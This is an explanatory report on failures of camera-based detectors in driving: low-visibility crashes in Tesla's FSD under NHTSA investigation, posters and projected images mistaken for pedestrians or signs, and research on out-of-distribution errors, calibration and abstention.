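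### Crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust

An investigation of Tesla by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, provides evidence from real roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone to steer, accelerate and brake, and the driver has to supervise it at all times. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and then introduced what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

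NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's FSD in low visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes just before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

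NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

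These cases concern a whole supervised system, in which a crash happens only if FSD responds wrongly to the road, the degradation software warns too late or not at all, and the driver fails to step in. If FSD never detected a vehicle, the detector seems to have missed it. If FSD detected a vehicle and then lost it, the detector may have missed it in later frames, or the software that follows objects from frame to frame may have made an error. The cause isn't clear from NHTSA's summary.

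NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, names glare, fog and airborne dust, so the investigation isn't mainly about dirt on the lens. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and gives rain as an example of something that wipers may clear. Mud that a car could wash off would seem to fall outside this definition.

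NHTSA believes the count of nine crashes may be too low for some periods, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged. The agency is also examining six later incidents. A crash rate can't be calculated from the count alone. NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage driven with FSD since July 2024, which would help to calculate a rate, but a rate for fog would require the mileage driven in fog.

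In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why and requested any tests of the effect on drivers. It also asked which updates since April 2023 had reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they had led to more missed hazards. Drivers may start to ignore a warning that comes on whenever the sun is low, but a system that warns less often is more likely to give no warning when the cameras can't see.

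Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also notes that in April 2025 Tesla announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for a technical description and test results. Even if the claim is correct, the technique doesn't help with fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera.

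Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

In a post that Jalopnik quotes, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave two reasons for dropping radar. He said the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

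The first reason depends on visibility. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the cameras show an open road, the software has to choose which signal to act on. In clear weather, the cameras may well be right more often, and braking for a false radar signal is dangerous too. In fog, the cameras are much less likely to be right. Radar could make the system worse on an average day but better when the cameras fail. To benefit from radar, the software must detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras, and the nine crashes raise doubts about whether it can.

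People drive by sight, which shows that it is possible, but not that current systems do it equally well. A driver blinded by the sun can lower the visor, move their head or slow down. People also crash in fog.

Cameras are also among the cheapest sensors for automated driving, according to Ceccarelli and Secci, and Uřičář and colleagues point out that roads are designed for human sight. Radar, for example, can't read a speed limit sign. Of these two advantages, only the low price is a reason to use cameras without other sensors.

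The opposing case is that other sensors keep working when cameras fail, but neither source cited here gives measurements. Jalopnik argues that the conditions in the Tesla crashes have little effect on radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser light. This is more plausible for radar, because fog and dust also scatter laser light. Uřičář and colleagues state that dirt degrades cameras much more than other sensors.

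A second camera may be enough to deal with mud. The two-camera detectors DSGN and Disp R-CNN lost 3 and 6 points of AP for flat boxes when one lens had rain on it, while the single-camera detectors lost 15 to 21. The two groups differ in design, so the second camera may not be the only reason. A large change in the brightness of one camera still severely reduced the performance of both two-camera detectors. Fog and low sun, unlike a splash of mud, usually affect both cameras at once, so the case for radar is strongest in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating.

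Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show whether Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented any of the crashes. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind the document, and for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change. Comparing the same cars in the same fog with and without radar would give much better evidence than the nine crashes.

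## Posters, billboards and projected images

A detector may report a picture of a pedestrian as a real one, even in clear weather and with a clean lens. Billboards, bus shelters and the sides of buses often carry large photographs of people. Whether a detection on such a photograph counts as an error depends on how the data set's annotators treated people on posters.

### How data sets label pictures of people

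The annotators of INRIA, the photographs used to train most detectors in the Caltech studies, seem to have had no fixed rule for whether to box depictions of people. In *A methodology for training and evaluating Pedestrian Detectors*, Taiana (2015) found that the test images included a man on a poster with no box, a group of mannequins that all had boxes, and several people drawn on a wall, only one of whom had a box. The training images were inconsistent in the same way. Taiana thinks the right answer depends on what the detector is for.

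In 2009, Dollár and colleagues introduced the ignore region, which avoids the question. A detection inside an ignore region counts as neither correct nor false, and reporting nothing there doesn't count as a miss. For *CityPersons* (2017), annotators searched each image for what the paper calls fake humans, which are statues, mannequins, reflections and people on posters, and marked them as ignore regions. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger collection from 31 European cities. This collection also has ignore regions, and its labelling rules cover large posters and reflections.

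Open Images, a general collection of photographs, labels a depiction with the class of the object it shows and adds a flag to mark it as a depiction. In an example from *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), two busts have boxes flagged as depictions of people. The flag is on 5.45% of the training boxes, or several hundred thousand.

These rules can change which of two detectors looks better. Suppose the test images show ten pedestrians and two people on posters. Detector A reports all twelve, and detector B reports only the ten pedestrians.

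| Rule for the posters | A: precision / recall | B: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "person" | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.83 |
| Left unlabelled | 0.83 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Ignore region | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Ignore regions penalize neither detector, but they also leave the difference between the two out of the score. A developer who wants to know whether a car will brake for posters has to count detections on posters separately.

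The labels affect training too. If posters have "person" boxes, the detector learns to report them as people. If they are unlabelled, it learns to treat them as background. If they are marked as ignore regions and the training program skips those, the detector learns nothing from the posters directly, but it still learns from thousands of real people who look much the same. A detection on a poster can therefore agree with the training labels and still be wrong for a car that uses the detector.

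*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street data sets, shows that annotators also make mistakes, drawing boxes meant for distant groups of people around figures on posters, reflections on car bodies and passengers behind bus windows.

### Why one image is not enough

A single image contains no direct measurement of distance. In a simple camera model, the height of an object in the image is

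h = f · H / Z,

where H is its real height, Z its distance and f the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres is 85 pixels high. So is a picture of a person 0.85 metres tall at 10 metres, or one 3.4 metres tall at 40 metres.

The rest of the image can help distinguish a person on a poster from a real one. The poster may have a frame, and the person's feet may be well above the ground. Detectors respond to surroundings, as the tests with unusual backgrounds showed, but training does little to teach them these clues if the images contain few posters labelled as background. The clues can also be weak, as with a life-size photograph on a bus shelter, close to the pavement, which looks much like a person standing there.

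In *Three-dimensional reconstruction using SFM for actual pedestrian classification*, Gomez-Donoso, Castano-Amoros and colleagues (2023) used YOLOv3, which labelled people on advertisements as "person". They argue that a detector working from flat images would accept every depiction of a person as a person. That is probably too strong, since a detector trained on many posters labelled as background should learn to reject some of them.

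Object detectors can misclassify something that resembles a traffic sign or light even when nobody intended the resemblance. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) cites two press reports of this happening in Teslas. In Forbes's report, a car slowed to a stop because its software classified a Burger King sign as a stop sign. In Business Insider's, a car tried to slow down for the moon, which its software had classified as a yellow traffic light. The moon appears about half a degree across, the same as a 30-centimetre lamp 34 metres away, so the software could not have ruled it out by its size in the image.

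### Projected people and signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested how commercial driver-assistance systems respond to images projected on a surface or shown on a screen. They call such an image a phantom because it looks like an object but has no depth. They tested the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but doesn't control the car, and two hardware versions of the Tesla Model X.

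In one test, the researchers projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 miles per hour. The car braked to 14 miles per hour. In another, a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in a video advertisement, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device gave false notifications in response to projected road signs.

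These demonstrations show that the reaction can happen, but not how often it would happen in traffic. The "billboard" in the stop-sign test was a television standing in the middle of the road, where a camera has a much better view of it than of most billboards. When the researchers projected stop signs on a white screen two metres ahead of the Tesla, the car recognised every sign that stayed visible for half a second or more.

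The Tesla braked for the projected pedestrian even though it had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which can detect a projection. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acts on a camera detection that no other sensor confirms. If they are right, adding a sensor wouldn't have helped unless Tesla also changed how the software combines their readings. But a car that ignored every pedestrian its radar missed would also ignore some real ones.

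The researchers say that phantoms are not bugs in the usual sense, since the detectors never learned to distinguish real objects from fake ones. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) similarly describes projected lane markings as exploiting a model's intended function rather than a vulnerability. Unlike the computed patches mentioned earlier, whose patterns look meaningless to a person, a projected pedestrian looks like a pedestrian to everyone. However, a human driver usually also notices that it is a projection.

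Projections show up poorly in daylight, but flat pictures of vehicles on the road surface don't have this limitation. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) tested such pictures on four detectors (YOLOv5, SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet) in a driving simulator, and all four reported a vehicle where there was only a picture. Each did so in every frame at one or more distances below 10 metres, but the effect depended on the viewing position and was weaker in simulated rain. These results don't establish that a real car would brake for such a picture.

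### A lottery advertisement read as a speed limit

In the 2022 study, Nassi and colleagues tested printed advertisements on one product, the Mobileye 630 PRO, which has a camera on the windscreen and a small display for the driver.

The researchers first projected road signs in colours that no real sign has, and the device reported all of them as real. It also reported signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. The researchers concluded that the device recognises signs by shape and ignores colour and context. The evidence about context comes from only a few projections onto a single tree, so the device may give some weight to a sign's surroundings, but too little to reject a clear sign shape.

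They then fixed a lottery advertisement with a row of winning numbers to the back of a car and followed it in a closed parking lot. The device displayed a speed limit of 30 km/h in one run and 50 km/h in another. The researchers had altered the advertisement to include the 30, but the 50 was already in the original, so an ordinary advertisement could cause the same error without an attacker.

The study gives no success rate. It also claims more than it tested when it describes cars slowing down and causing congestion. The Mobileye device only informs the driver, who can disregard a "30" on the display after seeing a lottery advertisement ahead. A car that sets its own speed from detected signs might slow down, but the researchers didn't test one.

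Nassi and colleagues point out that a person printed on the side of a bus may not matter much, because the car has to avoid hitting the bus anyway. But if the bus is parked at the kerb, out of the car's path, software that predicts movement might predict that the "pedestrian" will step into the road, causing the car to brake unnecessarily.

They suggest several remedies:

- Road authorities could print a code on each real sign that confirms its content and location. Someone who falsified the car's GPS position could make a code from elsewhere appear valid.
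- Cars could check signs against a shared database of sign locations, which requires a steady internet connection and honest contributions from other drivers.
- Cars could use a sensor that measures depth, such as lidar. This wouldn't stop someone from putting up a solid counterfeit sign.

Depth sensing is also less useful for identifying images of road signs than images of people, because real signs are flat too. Lidar might still show that a "sign" is part of the back of a bus. Lidar can also produce false detections. *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports that a detector working on lidar scans labelled a mirror reflection as a car with a score of up to 0.705, about the same as its median score for real objects.

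### Four checks on a road sign

Nassi and colleagues designed a second stage, called GhostBusters, that checks road signs after the detector has found them. It uses only camera images. Four small neural networks each examine one property:

1. The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself removed, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
2. The surface network looks for textures that a real sign wouldn't have, such as bricks or leaves showing through.
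3. The light network checks whether the brightness is unusual, since a projected sign often gives off more light than a real one reflects.
4. The depth network receives the motion of each part of the image between frames. When the car moves, nearby things shift more than distant ones, whereas everything on a single flat surface shifts together.

A fifth network combines the results of the other four into one decision. GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs, while a single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Without GhostBusters, seven road-sign detectors accepted between 81% and 99.7% of the phantoms as real.

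The researchers recorded the real signs at night and projected the phantoms onto only nine surfaces, so the result may not carry over to a printed advertisement in daylight, which gives off no extra light. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 1,700. A car passes many signs on a long drive, and wrongly rejecting a real stop sign is probably worse than stopping for a projected one.

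### Testing whether a pedestrian is flat

The method of Gomez-Donoso and colleagues is for people, who have depth where posters don't. It recovers depth from the motion of an ordinary camera, as follows:

1. The car takes eight images while it is moving. A technique called structure from motion finds the same details in several images and calculates where they must be in space. The result is a cloud of 3D points and the camera's position for each image.
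2. YOLOv3 draws boxes around everything that looks like a person in the last image.
3. The software projects the 3D points back into that image and collects those inside each box. It discards points much nearer or farther than the average, which mostly belong to the road or the background.
4. It picks three of the remaining points at random, lays a plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to that plane. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps the plane with the most points.
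5. If that plane is upright and contains more than a set share of the points, the software classifies the object as a depiction. Otherwise, it classifies it as a person.

Suppose a box contains 200 points and the limit is 50%. If 160 of them lie close to one upright plane, the share is 80% and the object counts as a depiction. If the best-fitting upright plane has only 80 points close to it, the share is 40% and the object counts as a person.

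A walking person moves between images, so the reconstructed points are noisy and rarely flat, which helps the software tell the person from a poster. Sometimes the best plane through the points is horizontal, but the software still doesn't treat the person as a poster, because it requires the plane to be upright.

In simulated scenes, the best settings correctly classified over 99% of the people and over 98% of the pictures. Real reconstructions contained more noise, so the researchers lowered the share of points required to classify an object as flat from 80% to 50%. They tested the method on smartphone images of 46 people and 30 depictions.

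| Test images | People classified as people | Depictions classified as depictions |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone images | 97.8% (45 of 46) | 86.7% (26 of 30) |
| University of Sydney campus | 98.4% (182 of 185) | None in the images |

The paper's summary rounds the smartphone results to "more than 87%" and "almost 98%". The first figure is based on only 30 depictions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%. The researchers also chose the final settings by trying several on the same smartphone images, so the method may do worse on other streets.

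The method often fails on reflections in shop windows. It can also classify a pedestrian very close to a wall as a picture, because many of the points in the box belong to the wall. Points on the ground can have a similar effect.

Other failures are inherent in the method. It needs a moving camera, so a car waiting at a crossing can't use it on someone who has just arrived. It can't reject statues or mannequins because they aren't flat, and an advertisement wrapped around a column might pass as a person for the same reason.

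Parallax is also harder to detect at a distance. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves one metre sideways. Two points on a person 10 metres away, one 20 centimetres behind the other, shift in the image by amounts that differ by about 2 pixels. At 30 metres, the difference is about 0.2 pixels, which is easily lost in noise. A car mostly drives forwards, which produces even smaller differences for objects straight ahead.

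Using the method as a filter to delete boxes would be risky. In the two real tests, it classified 4 of 231 people as depictions, or 1.7%. If a car passed 1,000 people and 10 posters, a filter with these error rates would remove about 9 false detections and 17 correct ones. Braking for a poster can cause a rear-end collision, but deleting a real pedestrian's box can cause the car to hit them. The car would therefore do better to weigh a flat result against other evidence, such as whether the supposed pedestrian ever moves.

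## How this differs from ordinary generalisation

Detectors also make mistakes on ordinary photographs. Faster R-CNN misses more than a quarter of the objects in the standard COCO test. The misses behind mud and the false detections on posters could therefore be the usual errors in larger numbers, which more training data would reduce. They could also be errors that are no less likely when a detector does well on ordinary images.

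### What a low test error guarantees

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 image regions at random from the training distribution, keeps them out of training, and finds that the detector gets 10% of them wrong. Its error rate on new regions from that distribution is then very probably between 9.4% and 10.6%. This is ordinary generalisation, and the estimate holds for any kind of network, but only if the new regions come from the same distribution.

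The test estimates the average loss over that distribution,

R_p(f) = Σ p(x) · loss(f, x),

where p(x) is the probability of region x and the loss measures how wrong detector f is on it. A region with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. Two detectors could agree on every region that the training distribution can produce, give opposite outputs on a bathtub in the road, and have exactly the same R_p. No number of test samples from p would tell them apart.

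Regions that are merely rare add little to the total error. If 0.5% of regions are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the detector's error is 90% on those and 10% on the rest, the total error is 0.995 × 10% + 0.005 × 90% = 10.4%. Removing every error on the OOD regions would lower the total by 0.45 points, while cutting the ordinary error from 10% to 9% would lower it by about one point. A developer who looks only at the total will therefore work on the ordinary regions.

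A standard statistical correction for appearance shift is to reweight the training data. Each training region x gets the weight q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is its probability in the training data and q(x) is its probability in use. The weighted average loss then estimates the loss in use. This method assumes that the correct output for a given region stays the same, as it does for a pedestrian in fog.

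If 10 of 10,000 training images show fog, but 20% of driving in a town is in fog, each fog image gets a weight of 0.2/0.001 = 200 and each clear image a weight of about 0.8. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but ten images account for a fifth of it, and one badly labelled fog image counts as much as 250 clear ones. If no training images show fog, the weight would be 0.2/0, and there is nothing to reweight. Unknown objects cause a further problem, because even many training images of camels don't help if the annotators had no class for them.

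In practice nobody knows the image distribution p(x), and hardly any photograph repeats a training image exactly. Detectors handle new photographs of cars because the network computes similar features for these cars and the ones in its training images. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine how far from the training images a detector keeps working, and researchers have had to measure it.

### Corrupted photographs, cartoons and tattoos

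Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, altered the test images of three datasets with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, each at five levels of severity. They forbid training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on changes absent from training. Averaged over all 75 versions, Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its average precision (AP) on Pascal VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with many small objects. In one example, Faster R-CNN labels a dragon "bird", but doesn't detect it at all after snow is added.

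*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 6,782 real images from the internet, because synthetic corruption can't change an object's shape or material. The images show COCO's 80 classes in bad weather and as paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 37.4 on COCO to an average of 16.4 on these images. It scored 25.1 on the weather images, which keep most of the objects' detail, and 9.8 on sketches, which have no colour or texture.

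The distance between a set of images and the training data does not reliably predict how much accuracy a detector will lose. COCO-O is about three times as far from COCO as the corrupted photographs are (132 against 41), by a common statistical measure of distance between image collections. Yet Faster R-CNN lost 56% of its accuracy on COCO-O and 50% on the corrupted photographs.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, 2026) tested recent detectors such as YOLOv10 on similarly corrupted images and found that accuracy still falls steadily as the corruption gets worse.

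### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Detectors that do better on COCO mostly do better on shifted images too. Mao and colleagues fitted a line to eleven classic detectors and found a slope of 0.45, so a detector with an mAP of 40 on COCO should score about 18 on COCO-O. They call the distance from this line effective robustness:

ER = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO.

With many of the newer components tested, detectors scored about as well on the shifted images in COCO-O as their COCO scores predict. DETR scored 42.0 on COCO but 17.1 on COCO-O, which is 1.8 points lower than predicted. Faster R-CNN with a newer transformer backbone scored 4.3 points higher than predicted. Transformers therefore seem to help on shifted images when they extract the features, but DETR's way of turning features into boxes did not help.

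The two benchmarks give very similar results for this difference between backbones and heads, the later parts of the network that classify regions and adjust boxes. The table gives mAP on COCO and on the altered or collected images.

| Detector | Shifted test | COCO | Shifted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | Corruptions | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
| Same, with a larger backbone | Corruptions | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 |
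| Same as the first, with a better head (Cascade) | Corruptions | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | COCO-O | 37.4 | 16.4 | 21.0 |
| Same, with a newer backbone | COCO-O | 45.6 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Same as the fourth, with a better head (Cascade) | COCO-O | 40.3 | 18.2 | 22.1 |

A detector with a better backbone loses about as many points on corrupted images as one with a worse backbone, so the whole gain on COCO carries over. Only about half of the gain from a better head carries over. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that a head can't recover information that the backbone has lost. Blur was an exception in their tests, since the number of points lost to it varied.

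These trends apply to trained classes. An image that contains only unknown objects has no correct boxes, so recall and AP are undefined and there is no trend line like the one for COCO-O. A detector that scores high on COCO-O will probably find a snow-covered car, but its score doesn't indicate what it will report for an unknown object such as a mattress.

### Which component misses the object

A rise in misses may mean that the usual failures are more frequent, or that a different part of the detector has started to fail. Sorting the misses by the five causes, from a missing candidate region to a wrong choice in non-maximum suppression, can show which has happened. On COCO, Miller and colleagues traced 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses to the classifier scoring the object as background. Another 20% had no candidate region, and in 12% the classifier chose another trained class. Suppression caused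 7% and the box adjustment less than 3%.

In a second paper, *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller, Goode and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, both trained on COCO, on five collections. They counted an object as missed if it had no well-placed box of the right class with a score of at least 0.3.

| Test images | Missed by Faster R-CNN | Missed by RetinaNet | What stands out among the causes |
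|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 28.8% | 32.7% | More objects without a candidate region |
| Pascal VOC | 11.5% | 12.1% | Very similar to ExDark |
| ExDark (low light) | 28.5% | 30.3% | Very similar to Pascal VOC |
| ObjectNet (odd angles and places) | 52.7% | 45.4% | More confusion with other trained classes |
| COD10K (camouflage) | 37.5% | 38.5% | More objects scored as background |

Darkness seems to change only the number of misses. Both detectors missed about two and a half times as many objects in ExDark as in Pascal VOC, with nearly the same mix of causes. Odd viewpoints and camouflage change both the number and the mix of causes. In the earlier paper, the mix changed even more for pictures that a robot took while a person rotated books, bottles and cups in front of it. The share of misses due to confusion with another class was 44 percentage points higher than on COCO for Faster R-CNN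 and 55 points higher for RetinaNet, probably because COCO shows few objects from those angles.

A change in the mix of causes behind a detector's misses doesn't prove that the images are outside the training data, because the mix depends on what the test images contain, whether or not similar images were in the training set. COCO and Pascal VOC are both collections of everyday photographs, but their mixes differ because COCO has more small objects, which candidate regions often fail to cover. On images from an underground robotics competition, 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses happened because the classifier mistook objects for background, even though the researchers had trained the detector on the competition team's own images.

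### False detection or silence

These studies examine classes seen in training as they become harder to recognise. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what a neural network does with content that resembles nothing in its training data. None was written for detectors, but each leads to a prediction about whether a detector will produce a false detection or no detection.

**Confidence that grows without limit.** Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into pieces and computes a linear function on each. If an input x grows by a factor α, it eventually stays within one piece, and from there each logit has the form

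z_i = α · a_i + b_i.

The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows with α, and softmax gives the top class a score that approaches 1.

For a detector with a background class, the outcome depends on which logit grows fastest. In the camel example, doubling every logit made the false "horse" detection more confident. If the horse and background logits are swapped, the same doubling raises the background score to 0.87 and lowers the horse score from 0.24 to 0.12. The theorem predicts extreme scores but not which kind of error they produce. In RetinaNet, which has no background logit, a class's score approaches 1 if its logit keeps rising and 0 if it keeps falling, so the detector reports no object only if every class's logit falls.

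The theorem also concerns inputs that no camera produces, such as a photograph of a car with every pixel value multiplied by a thousand. Pixel values in real photographs have a fixed maximum, so a photograph of a mattress is not an input of this kind. The theorem proves that nothing in the design of these networks prevents high confidence far from the training data, but it doesn't prove that they will be highly confident about a mattress.

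In experiments reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), networks' features tended to shrink as inputs became less like the training data, and their outputs moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best answer a network could give without using its input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, that answer is the share of each class in the training data.

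Most training examples for a detector are background, so on this account it should report nothing in unfamiliar regions unless its threshold is low. If 75% of the regions used to train a classifier are background, 20% are cars and 5% are pedestrians, its scores on unfamiliar regions drift towards 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then report nothing, while one with a threshold of 0.1 would report cars.

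The same calculation works for DETR, which makes 100 predictions per image, while a typical COCO photograph contains about seven objects. Its training gives the "no object" class a weight of 0.1, so the roughly 93 empty predictions count as 9.3 and the objects as about 7. The constant for "no object" is then about 0.57, and the 80 trained classes share the other 0.43, so none of them could reach a threshold of 0.5.

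**Absence of familiar features.** In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), Dietterich and Guyer argue that networks recognise novelty only through the absence of familiar features. Training produces features that respond to the parts and textures of the trained classes, and a new object gets low scores if it triggers few of them.

A detector should then output nothing for a pile of crates that shares no parts with its classes, but label an elephant as a cow because legs and hide are present. It should give a high score to a poster of a pedestrian, which has nearly all the familiar features, and miss an object when opaque mud hides its features. The account also suggests that an unfamiliar object is more likely to get a false label when it is next to a familiar one, because the receptive field takes in the neighbour's features.

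| Account | Silence if | False detection if |
|---|---|---|
| Growing confidence | The background logit grows fastest | The logit of a trained class grows fastest |
| Drift towards a constant | Background dominates training | The threshold is below the constant for a common class |
| Absence of familiar features | The region has few parts of trained classes | The region has many such parts |

The evidence from detectors mostly favours the last two. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024) ran Faster R-CNN and DETR on photographs containing none of COCO's 80 classes, and report that the detectors predicted only background, with high probability. In their example, a car whose detector was trained only on traffic classes couldn't distinguish a flock of sheep on the road from an empty road.

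"Only" is probably too strong. In the benchmark that Montoya and colleagues examined, Faster R-CNN trained on everyday photographs produced at least one detection in most of the unfamiliar COCO images. Both findings can be true, because a detector makes 100 or more predictions per image, and one false box among them is barely visible in a chart of all predictions.

As the familiarity account predicts, Montoya and colleagues found that objects resembling the trained classes were the most likely to get a false label, and that detectors mostly produced no box for the least similar ones. The drift account also predicts no boxes for very dissimilar objects, but it is less able to explain why a detector labels an elephant as a cow and not, for instance, as the most common class in the training set.

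An experiment could separate the two more clearly. If outputs drift towards the training frequencies, changing the weight of the background class should change how a detector responds to unfamiliar objects, even if its features stay the same. Huseljic and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of DETR's last layers with different background weights, but they measured the effect only on trained classes, where a higher weight improved the scores, and left unfamiliar objects for future work.

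### Confidence scores under shift

A detector's errors do less harm if its confidence scores fall along with its accuracy. Researchers call scores calibrated if they match how often the detector is right, so that 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) also includes box placement in its definition, so the score should equal precision multiplied by the average overlap between the correct boxes and their objects. If 80% of the detections at some score are correct and the correct boxes overlap their objects by 0.75 on average, that score should be 0.6.

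Appearance shift doesn't always worsen calibration. Huseljic and colleagues compared DETR's results on COCO with its results on Open Images photographs of the same classes. For ten traffic classes, mAP fell from 0.488 on COCO to 0.381 on Open Images, and calibration error rose from 0.059 to 0.099. For giraffes and elephants, both measures improved slightly because the animals in the Open Images photographs were larger and easier to detect.

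The traffic result is also worrying because the spread of uncertainty over the detector's predictions looked the same on the shifted photographs as on COCO. A user could not tell from the scores that they had become less trustworthy.

Oksuz and colleagues adjusted each detector's scores with a simple regression fitted on ordinary images. This reduced Faster R-CNN's calibration error from 43.3% to 17.7%. On corrupted images the error was 18.1%, although accuracy was clearly worse. This is more encouraging than the traffic result, but the two studies define calibration error differently, and the detector in Oksuz and colleagues' study could reject the most severely corrupted images. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues later argued that common ways of evaluating calibrated detectors lead to incorrect conclusions.

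Calibration is also an average, so like total error it can hide a small group of bad scores. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.9, and 900 are correct. If it also reports 20 wrong boxes on unknown objects with the same score, the share of correct boxes drops only to 88%. The scores still look well calibrated, although those 20 boxes should have scored 0.

Becker and colleagues tested whether scores can be used to detect corrupted images. The best score-based signal separated clean from corrupted COCO images with an AUROC of 53% at the mildest level of corruption, close to chance, and 78% at the most severe. They then trained a small additional network on the detector's features to group images by type of corruption, regardless of what the images show, and measured each new image's distance from clean ones. This distance gave an AUROC of 89% at the mildest level and 97%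 at the most severe.

Real weather was harder. On one set of driving images, the new method reached 69% for heavy snow and 77% for dense fog. Adding artificial weather to its training raised these figures to 72% and 82%. The method isn't designed to flag an unfamiliar object, such as a camel, in clear weather. Becker and colleagues treat damaged images and unknown objects as separate problems, and warn that general OOD methods may flag a clean photograph of a new scene but miss a damaged one.

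### More data or a way to abstain

On one view, all these failures differ from ordinary errors only in degree. Nothing is permanently outside the training data, because a developer who finds a failure can collect images of it. Detectors built on very large models did much better on COCO-O than classic ones, and Michaelis and colleagues improved robustness to every corruption by adding copies of the training images repainted in the style of random paintings. These copies don't look like snow or blur, so training data can help with conditions it doesn't contain. The penalty also stays fixed as backbones get stronger, so general progress in detection carries over to these conditions.

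The opposing view is that a detector needs a way to abstain, however much data it is trained on. New objects keep appearing, and robustness to one change doesn't always extend to another. Michaelis and colleagues cite a study in which training image classifiers on one kind of corruption did not improve their performance on other kinds. A developer also can't estimate the error on content that nobody has collected, so no test can show that the training data is sufficient.

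For appearance shift, the first view is better supported. The correct output for a snow-covered car is a box and a class that the detector already knows, and more varied training has brought detectors closer to giving it. For unknown objects, more images alone may make matters worse. A street detector trained on thousands of images with unlabelled mattresses learns to score mattresses as background, so it goes from making false detections on them to not detecting them at all. Avoiding this requires a new label or a new kind of output, however many images the detector trains on.

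Abstaining has its own cost. A car that hands control back to the driver whenever a scene looks slightly odd would be nearly useless.

### A test that scores the two cases differently

Oksuz and colleagues built this trade-off into a test they call self-aware object detection. The detector must first accept or reject each image, then provide accurate boxes with calibrated scores for the images it accepts.

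| Image | If the detector accepts it | If the detector rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classes, no corruption or severity 1 or 3 | Evaluators grade its boxes and scores | Penalty |
| Trained classes, severity 5 | Evaluators grade its boxes and scores | No penalty |
| No trained class | Penalty | Correct |

The middle row accounts for the possibility that heavy corruption may leave too little in the image to detect anything. The test uses 155,000 images for each of two settings, everyday photographs and driving. Even the uncorrupted images come from a different collection than the training images.

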